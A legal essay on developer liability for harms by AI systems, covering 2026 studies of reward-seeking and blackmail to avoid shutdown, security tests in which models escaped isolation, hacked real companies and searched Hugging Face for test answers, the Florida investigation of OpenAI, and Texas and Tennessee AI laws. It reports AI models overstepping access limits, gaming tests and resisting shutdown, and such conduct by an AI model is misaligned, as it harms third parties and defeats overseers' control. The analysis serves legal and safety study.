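Later research makes it harder to call the flattery in the April update a fluke. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They took early and late copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents so that it believed either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks or that it rewarded honesty. The documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite. The researchers then gave each copy coding work it could finish only by breaking a promise.

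| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The grader's supposed preference shifted the early copy's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late copy's by 78. These copies had no safety training, so the rates do not describe a commercial product. Still, the researchers expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. A developer who rewards a model for winning approval should now expect it to seek approval. Good test scores will also be a weaker defense, because a model may do well on a test only because it has learned to satisfy graders.

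A developer can be similarly misled about whether it has corrected a fault. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained it on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the measured rate of misbehavior from 22 percent to 15 percent, and to about 3 percent when the sample answers also gave ethical reasons. But training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well on the test with far less data, and did better on a broader assessment. A company that trains away the exact behavior reported to it, reruns the same test and announces a fix has therefore taken less care than it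 appears to have.

The explanations in a specification can also affect how a model behaves. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small model on documents about different specifications. One specification explained a preference for certain cheeses by their low price, and the other explained it by a preference for American things. Both copies then received the same training on the cheese preferences alone. Afterward, the first favored cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. In a separate test with safety rules, one model trained on the rules without explanations twisted them to justify harmful acts in 20 percent of cases. The rate fell to 2 percent when the specification also explained the values behind the rules.

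Such an experiment could help a plaintiff prove causation, which is difficult in *Raine*. Li and colleagues changed the specification, kept the later training the same and measured the difference in behavior. An expert could in principle do the same with the rule about staying in conversations on suicide, but would need OpenAI's training data and enough computing power to repeat part of GPT-4o's training.

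## Break-ins by AI models during security tests in 2026

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to attack those companies, so no developer specified the harm to them. But the developers had specified hacking and left the method open, and Anthropic and OpenAI had also switched off their usual safeguards.

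### What the tests asked for

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Each prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had noticed. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

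In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in that run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then reasoned that it was in a simulation. A third model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

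Google's three incidents also took place in Irregular's tests, in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company again had a real company's name, internet access was again open by mistake, and Gemini stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Meta had one incident, which it blamed on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CBS News (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*).

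OpenAI (2026) explains that it ran a hard test called ExploitGym in an environment isolated from the internet. It left out the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full ability. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in other software, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

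| Developer | What failed | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internet access left open by mistake | In July, mostly an operational failure; in September, misaligned behavior |
| Google | The same | No damage and no misalignment |
| Meta | The same | An error by Irregular |
| OpenAI | The isolation, with no monitor watching the models' reasoning | Misaligned behavior and a "warning shot" |

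Google's conclusion, reported in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), rests partly on the fact that Gemini stopped. That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because when Anthropic reran its own model from earlier points in the run where it had stopped, the model usually kept attacking.

Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5 after similar experiments. Researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this "recklessness". In law, that term would apply to a person or a company, so Anthropic's finding about Claude doesn't show that Anthropic itself was reckless.

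### Who intended the break-in

A person who knowingly did what these models did would have committed a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advised its clients. The act's main offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in that offense, partly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files. Even the offense of recklessly damaging a computer requires the unauthorized access to be intentional.

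The engineers who ran the tests intended a break-in, but only into a practice machine that they had permission to attack. An engineer who believes the target is a practice machine does not intend to enter a real company's system, just as someone who takes a stranger's coat believing it to be their own does not intend to steal. The same applies to Irregular's staff. A model can't be a defendant, whatever its reasoning contains.

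In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program onto the internet. It multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain unauthorized access but not that he intended to cause damage, so losing control of the program was no defense. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the engineers in 2026 had tried, however badly, to keep their models out of them.

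Federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes another to commit an offense. An engineer who directed Claude to break into a competitor's systems could not escape liability by blaming Claude, but the engineer must have acted willfully.

The people running a test could also form intent during the break-in. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* considered what the people running a trading program had learned up to the moment of the contract, and a criminal court could do the same for a hacking test. OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. If an engineer had watched and let them continue to see how far they would get, that engineer would have found it much harder to deny intent. OpenAI says nobody at the company connected its tests with the intrusion until July 20.

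Hugging Face called the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Above the Law. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general later asked OpenAI to preserve its records. Law firms quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* said no court had decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion. On August 5 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act over Perplexity's AI agents, but those agents were acting for human users.

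Victims can also sue under the act, but they too must prove intentional access, and the act expressly excludes suits over negligently designed software. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who recklessly or negligently releases a system capable of serious hacking.

### Carelessness in the set-up

Negligence is much easier to show. Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason to switch off their safeguards, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But this left isolation from the internet as the main protection, and a reasonable developer would have checked it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody had adequately validated the connections or watched the runs live. It also thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems it could attack. In Hand's formula,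 the burden of adding that list is about as small as the burden of adding the sentence about seeing a doctor.

Meta's reply that Irregular made the mistake is only a partial defense. A company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, but courts make an exception for work that is dangerous without special precautions, such as blasting. Testing a hacking model might qualify. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, that failure was the companies' as well as Irregular's.

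OpenAI had better isolation than the others but also more warning. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system |
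| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |

The decision to resume on July 7 is more important than the June decision, because the later runs did the damage. The June decision looks reckless, since people who knew that a hacking test was out of bounds let it continue. By July 7, OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents escaped through a different flaw. The leaders handling the response did not understand what the message board meant. As in *Bank of New England*, different employees knew different facts. Proving conscious disregard would require showing what the people who approved the restart knew.

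A negligence claim doesn't require intent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere but had not applied them to these tests. It had also given the models tasks that might have had no solution, with little training in when to give up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

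The bigger obstacle for Hugging Face is the kind of loss it suffered. Courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial loss, without injury or property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule against businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its servers, but much of its cost probably came from investigating the intrusion and replacing credentials. California law, at least, would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the models acted autonomously.

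### How one incident changes the next

The incidents became public in nearly the reverse of the order in which they happened. Anthropic's earliest was in January, Google's were in May, and OpenAI's was in July, but OpenAI disclosed first, on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to search its records. A court therefore shouldn't judge Google's precautions in May by what everyone knew in August, just as Lord Denning declined to judge a hospital's conduct in 1947 by a textbook from 1951.

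There was some earlier warning in the paper introducing ExploitGym, which came out on May 11 with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's tests, but 90 didn't count because it had used a weakness other than the assigned one. Using an unassigned weakness inside a test is less alarming than leaving the test, but a plaintiff could argue that both are the same general kind of danger.

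Anthropic also had a record of its January incident for months without knowing it. A company that Claude attacked later could argue that Anthropic should have searched its records sooner. But an earlier search might also have missed the incident, as Anthropic's first large search did in July.

From August on, any developer running such tests had plenty of notice. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a developer repeated that many runs under the same conditions, it should expect about six more, and if the runs were independent, the chance of having none would be

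e^−6 ≈ 0.25 percent.

This calculation would give the developer statistical knowledge of a break-in. Such knowledge is not intent, but if the developer then changed nothing, that would be strong evidence of recklessness.

Developers now also have measurements of particular models. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The simulation may not predict real behavior well, but a company that has seen a 30 percent rate would struggle to argue that the next break-in was unforeseeable. Not every tester can blame a misconfiguration, either. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate incident that it reported in August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

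### Hilbert's layers of intent

Legal scholars disagree about how to treat an AI system that does something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. Hilbert traces every output to five layers of human intention: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the oversight afterward. OpenAI controlled all five in its test, while Irregular shared responsibility for the deployment in Anthropic's.

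Hilbert compares developers to makers of dice to explain how responsibility varies. Someone who makes a die with one face knows how it will land and intends that result. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the range of results but no particular roll, and is at most reckless or negligent about a harmful one. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer has shaped.

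In one version, harm follows if the same number comes up five times in a row. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 percent, which is about right for five rolls of one chosen number:

(1/6)⁵ ≈ 0.013 percent.

The chance that five rolls of a die all show the same number is about 0.077 percent, six times the chance that they all show a number chosen in advance. The probability of harm in a hacking test also depends on how specifically the harm is described, since a model is much less likely to attack Hugging Face in particular than to attack somebody.

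The die analogy doesn't imply that choosing an objective always amounts to intent, but some of Hilbert's other arguments nearly do. Hilbert writes that when a system develops unexpected behavior in pursuit of a human's goal, this "deepens" responsibility for setting the goal, and gives OpenAI's test as an example. Hilbert also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense for people to deny intending the means they take to a chosen end. But Anscombe was describing people who choose their own means, whereas in OpenAI's test the models chose to break in to reach a goal the engineers had set.

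A sales manager who sets a quota intends sales. If staff forge customers' signatures to meet it, the manager did not intend the forgery but may have been careless in setting a quota that nobody could meet honestly. OpenAI's unsolved tasks were like that quota. If choosing an objective were enough for intent, every failure of a trained model would be intentional, because every model has an objective. Hilbert avoids this result by grading responsibility, but for a break-in nobody specified, the grade depends mostly on foreseeability. This makes the theory close to ordinary negligence, though its layers still help identify whom to sue.

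### Judging the conduct and attributing it to a company

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape laws that depend on intention by using AI. They propose applying objective standards, as negligence law does, so that a company does not owe less care because it used a program instead of an employee.

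Comparing Claude's conduct with that of a careful human tester works well for the Mythos 5 incident. Publishing the package took so much effort that, as Anthropic acknowledges, a human tester would probably have realized the exercise had become real. A careful tester would have stopped and called someone. A court could therefore find that Claude's conduct fell short of that standard without deciding what Claude believed, which Anthropic could not determine even with full access to the model.

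A developer may take every reasonable precaution and still have its model break in. The developer is then liable if the court judges the model's conduct, much as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness, but not if the court judges the developer's own conduct. Ayres and Balkin's approach is most demanding if courts judge the model's conduct, because it then becomes strict liability for the developer. For crimes, they would let courts ascribe intention to a program based on its behavior. In these cases, a company could be convicted even though its staff had done nothing worse than misconfigure a test.

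Gervais and Nay treat intent as a legal tool that courts could use for AI systems, as they already do for corporations. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to its principal, the person or company it acts for. This puts responsibility on someone who can pay and change the system. It is harder to decide whether to attribute the model's apparent state of mind to the principal too.

If courts did both, OpenAI could be in serious legal trouble. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of its agents wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized", and continued. An employee who wrote that would give the company the intent that the computer-crime act requires. But other agents in the same tests called the activity unethical and refused to join, and the theory doesn't explain why the first agent's state of mind should count as the company's. Anthropic also regrets relying in July on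 what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Even the broad federal rule from *New York Central* requires an employee to act within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. OpenAI's agents were trying to do their assigned task, but looking for the answers defeated the purpose of the test. Attributing only the agents' conduct to the company avoids these problems. The company would be answerable for the break-in, but prosecutors would still have to find a person with the required mental state.

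### Ramakrishnan's duty and malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes two changes to negligence law. Under one, developers would owe a duty of care even for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would remove the main obstacle to Hugging Face's suit, the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

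The second change borrows from product liability, where jurors can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed, as when a new car's brakes stop working. If a model's behavior closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The extension to negligence matters for the 2026 break-ins because they happened during tests, before anyone sold the victims a product. The change would help the companies whose systems Gemini entered more than it would help Hugging Face, because OpenAI has published much of the evidence of its own mistakes and Google has published very little.

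It is less clear which break-ins would qualify. A person who entered three companies' systems honestly believing they were authorized targets would have made a mistake and committed no crime, so Gemini's conduct doesn't closely resemble a crime if a court takes its apparent belief into account. A court that looks only at outward conduct would find a close resemblance, but it would find the same for a tester who types the wrong address. It may be best to rely on the other trigger, legitimate expectations of safety, because a company with no part in a test can legitimately expect that the test won't break into its computers, whatever the model believed.

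The malfunction doctrine would make unspecified harm more expensive, but not as expensive as specified harm. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $10 million, and it has a 30 percent chance of proving carelessness from the developer's records. Its claim is worth about $3 million. If jurors could infer carelessness from the break-in and the chance rose to 70 percent, the claim would be worth $7 million. If an executive had ordered the break-in, the chance might be 95 percent, and the jury might add $20 million in punitive damages:

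0.95 × ($10 million + $20 million) = $28.5 million.

The executive would also face prosecution, and the company's insurer would probably refuse to pay, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured intended. The doctrine wouldn't guarantee a verdict against a developer whose model broke in unprompted, because jurors could infer carelessness but wouldn't have to. That developer could present evidence that it had checked the connections, limited the targets and watched the run, but such evidence wouldn't help the executive who gave the order.

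## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, and later reviewed his conversations with ChatGPT. A year after the shooting, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Nobody at OpenAI specified the killings, just as nobody specified the break-ins during the 2026 security tests. But this time a human committed the crime, so prosecutors can ask whether the company was an accomplice.

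### The investigation and the lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI on April 9, 2026, covering harm to children as well as the shooting (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). On April 21 he extended it to possible crimes, saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), says prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, with the dates of any changes, and charts showing who ran the company. The listed requests about the shooting itself cover only public statements, so they would not reveal whether anyone at OpenAI had seen Ikner's messages.

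On June 1 Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about how many deaths would make him notorious, when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the shooting, how to operate his handgun. OpenAI says it was not responsible for the shooting and is cooperating with the criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

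On September 8, Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). That same week, a federal judge sent the civil suit back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). In the request, he also cited OpenAI's systems breaking into outside servers (Sutton, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

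By early December there were no reports of charges against OpenAI or its employees, or of a ruling on the injunction. The federal judge decided only which court should hear the suit.

### What an accomplice must intend

Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier's announcement includes this rule but omits its intent requirement. In *Staten v. State* (1988), a case about a getaway driver, Florida's Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend the crime to be committed and do something to help. Judge Learned Hand described the federal rule similarly in 1938, writing that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about.

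Help is the easier element to prove, because a small amount is enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an English appeal in which the court imagined a husband who learns that someone intends to kill his wife and answers "oh goody". The court thought those words alone would be sufficient encouragement. The paper also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow after a chatbot had called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise". The answers that Florida quotes give information without such praise, and some of that information may not have helped. When Ikner asked about the student union, ChatGPT pointed to Friday evenings, but the shooting took place on a Thursday. Prosecutors would need other messages to show that ChatGPT helped him choose the time.

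Intent is much harder to prove. Uthmeier left it out of his remark about murder charges, but even a person who gave those answers would be guilty of murder only if they wanted Ikner to kill. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had that intent, as prosecutors in the Volkswagen case showed that supervisors intended to deceive. The complaint doesn't suggest that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting, or even allege that an employee read Ikner's messages beforehand.

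### Why general knowledge is not enough

Florida alleges that OpenAI knew its model might help criminals. The complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model may respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". That sentence introduces a description of how OpenAI was training the model to behave better, so it is weak evidence of indifference, but it is good evidence of statistical knowledge. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI could be practically certain that some would commit violent crimes and that the model would answer some of their questions.

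The US Supreme Court considered knowledge of this kind in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that allows damages claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to a terrorist attack. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms, and that their algorithms recommended its posts. The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user.

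*Taamneh* was a civil case under a federal statute, so it does not bind a Florida criminal court. But the justices drew on the ordinary law of accomplices. They worried that without some limit, a phone company would be an accomplice to every crime its customers planned by phone, and that worry applies at least as strongly when prison is possible. In 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to gun makers. Mexico had alleged that the gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through them, and the justices held that these allegations showed at most indifference.

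OpenAI's position is weaker than Twitter's in two ways. The relatives in *Taamneh* did not allege that the attackers had used the platforms to plan the nightclub shooting, whereas Florida alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT to prepare his. Twitter also carried messages written by other people, while ChatGPT wrote its own answers to Ikner. These differences strengthen the evidence that OpenAI helped Ikner, but they don't show that anyone at the company had joined in his plan.

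Knowledge can sometimes prove intent, though. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that for years sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company knew about this particular buyer and encouraged his orders, which had no plausible lawful purpose. OpenAI's general warning about its model shows none of these things.

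### Culpable negligence

Florida prosecutors could instead charge manslaughter by "culpable negligence," which doesn't require anyone to have wanted a death. Under the standard jury instruction, the defendant must have followed a course of conduct that they knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. The instruction also requires a reckless disregard of human life, so the charge may be no easier to prove than recklessness under the Model Penal Code, despite the words "should have known."

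Florida's Supreme Court showed how high that threshold is in *White Construction v. Dupont* (1984). A large loader had backed over a man at a mine, and the company knew the loader's brakes had not worked for some time. The court equated the conduct needed for punitive damages with the conduct needed for manslaughter, and held that the company's conduct fell short. A prosecutor will therefore struggle to meet the threshold in a case about a chatbot that answers questions about crowds.

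The state has to prove far less in its civil suit. Florida's trade-practices law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The gross negligence count is closer to manslaughter, since it alleges that OpenAI and Altman consciously disregarded people's safety. Its main example is the allegedly rushed launch of GPT-4o, which the Raines also cite. But the complaint's list of GPT-4o users omits Ikner. He probably used it, since it was ChatGPT's default model at the time, but prosecutors would have to prove that and show that longer testing would have changed the answers he received.

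Prosecutors would also have to show that those answers caused the deaths, although another person deliberately fired the gun. A shooter's own decision doesn't always break the chain of causation. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son shot and killed four students. But the Crumbleys knew which person was dangerous and had given him access to the gun. His school had called them in on the morning of the shooting over a drawing of a gun and a bleeding body.

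Florida has tried to hold a company criminally responsible for deaths before. In 1999 prosecutors in Miami charged SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, with murder and manslaughter over an airliner crash that killed 110 people. Its workers had packed oxygen generators for shipment without safety caps. The state dropped the homicide charges in 2001, when the company pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste offense, so no jury decided whether its carelessness was criminal.

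### OpenAI's defense

In a separate federal suit by a victim's widow, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no duty to alert anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also invokes the First Amendment, which the widow says cannot shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

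The first argument is strong for each question taken separately. Suppose ten million people a year ask a chatbot how a handgun works, and ten of them later commit a mass shooting. One such question then carries a risk of one in a million. But suppose 1,000 people a year ask that and also ask how many deaths would bring national news coverage and when a particular building is busiest, and five of them carry out an attack:

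5 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 200.

These figures are invented, but they show how the combination could be 5,000 times as alarming as the single question. A chatbot that retains earlier messages can use the combination. One in 200 might still not be "likely" enough for manslaughter, but it is ample for negligence, because a refusal would do very little harm to the other 995 people.

The second argument has some support in Florida. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court declined to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a patient's victim, partly because it thought violence too hard to predict. The legislature has since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police. A company that only supplies software seems even less likely to have a duty to warn. But the argument doesn't defeat the widow's whole case, because she also objects to what ChatGPT told the shooter,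 and a person with no duty to warn a victim can still be liable for helping the attacker.

### If a written rule had told the model to answer

The state's complaint barely uses OpenAI's written rules, citing the Model Spec only to argue that the court has jurisdiction over the nonprofit that publishes it. Suppose prosecutors found this instruction among the subpoenaed training materials: "Answer questions about past shootings, crowds and firearms in full, and do not ask why the user wants to know."

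| What prosecutors must prove | What the rule would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Help (accomplice) | The answers were a choice by OpenAI's staff and not an accident of training | Proof that the answers were of use to Ikner |
| Intent that the killings happen (accomplice) | Almost nothing | Someone at OpenAI who wanted a shooting |
| Reckless disregard of life (manslaughter) | The author had thought about such questions and decided against a precaution | Proof that death was likely and that the author should have known it |
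| Causation (manslaughter) | A link between the company's decision and the answers | Proof that the deaths would not have happened without them |

The rule would help a manslaughter case far more than a murder case. Like the fasting instruction, it proves that its author intended the answer. But the author could have been thinking of historians, novelists and gun owners, who send nearly all such questions.

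That could change if the rule said to keep answering "even if the user has said that he is going to kill people", because it would then apply only to people who had announced a crime. Tactical answers to them would have no more lawful purpose than the morphine orders in *Direct Sales*, and a jury could infer that the author was willing to help. OpenAI might reply that it wanted to keep a dangerous person talking, as a crisis line does. That goal could justify continuing the conversation, but not telling the person when a building is full.

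### Tumbler Ridge

A company can also learn of a particular danger without having specified any harmful behavior in advance. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for violent content in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Thirty new suits over the shooting brought the number of consumer-harm cases against OpenAI to more than 50 in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026).

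If that account is right, OpenAI can't reuse its Florida argument unchanged, because its employees knew of a named user and disagreed about how dangerous that user was. They had individualized knowledge, at least of the likely attacker, that a behavior specification could not have given them. That knowledge is better evidence of foreseeability than any rule about firearms would be.

It would still not make OpenAI an accomplice. Employees who argue over calling the police do not want a massacre, and banning an account takes help away from its user. The ban also complicates a negligence case. Once OpenAI had closed the account, its main remaining fault was not warning anyone, and the law generally imposes liability for that only where there is a duty to warn. If OpenAI had read the messages and left the account open, it would have been answering a person it had reason to fear, and the plaintiffs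 would not need to establish that duty.

On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about gun violence. They objected that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want human reviewers to read high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. A company that did this would prevent some attacks, but it would also have its employees' written assessments of many users who later turned violent. If a reviewer marked a threat as serious and nobody passed it on, the company could no longer say it had not known.

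## Laws that turn on what the developer intended

Florida's prosecutors have to apply accomplice rules that courts developed for people like getaway drivers, and the state's attorney general has asked for a new statute. Other legislatures have drafted laws specifically about AI. Some of these laws require intent, knowledge or recklessness, while others apply regardless of what the developer was thinking. What the developer must have intended, known or risked matters just as much. A written instruction is much stronger evidence under a law against building a chatbot that encourages suicide than under a law against causing a death.

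### The Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or engage in crime. A developer can violate the act even if nobody is hurt. A system prompt telling a chatbot to encourage suicidal users to kill themselves would be nearly enough to prove a violation.

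Other parts of the act are harder to violate. A developer breaks the rule on child abuse images and sexual deepfakes only if its "sole intent" was to produce or distribute them, or to help others do so. The developer of an image tool with any lawful purpose would not break the rule, even if it knew some customers were using the tool to make such images. This probably applies to Grok's "spicy" mode. The ban on discrimination also requires intent, and worse results for one group are not enough by themselves to show it.

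Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so victims can't sue under it. The attorney general must first give written notice and wait 60 days. A company that fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies pays nothing. Otherwise the penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured
- $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not
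- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues

If a company kept the suicide prompt running for 90 days, it would face daily penalties totaling at most $3.6 million (90 × $40,000). That is about 1 percent of what the New Mexico jury's findings cost Meta, even though the company's state of mind would be much worse than Meta's.

The defenses are odd for a law based on intent. A developer is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through outside feedback or testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognized risk framework. But a company can't use testing to discover a violation it intended, unless one team wrote the instruction and another found it. Courts must also presume that the defendant used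 "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although none of the prohibitions mentions care. These provisions may be left over from an earlier proposal, which *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act*, by the law firm Baker Botts, compares to the EU's AI Act.

Without a written instruction, the aim would be very hard to prove. A reward is seldom enough, because rewarding long conversations proves only that the developer wants long conversations. The best remaining evidence would be a choice between known alternatives. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot and releases the one that keeps people online longer, having seen that it also encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. The company could still argue that it aimed at longer sessions and merely knew about the encouragement. Texas criminal law, like the Model Penal Code, separates intent from knowledge, and the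 word "aims" in the act suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough. But the act doesn't define "intentionally", and a court could borrow the broader definition from tort law.

After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, the metrics used to judge its performance and its known limitations. The attorney general can also demand any other relevant document reasonably necessary to the investigation, which should include system prompts and test reports. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) points out that the act punishes only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate.

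### Tennessee's felony bill

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), as introduced, would have made it a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, to "knowingly train" an AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. The same penalty would have applied to training an AI to provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. Victims could have claimed $150,000 without proving the size of their loss, plus punitive damages. The National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalize mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot.

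That objection is sound. Hardly any developers knowingly train a model to encourage suicide, but many knowingly train models to sound human and respond kindly. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to support users in distress, so under this bill the document could have helped convict the company even if every user had benefited.

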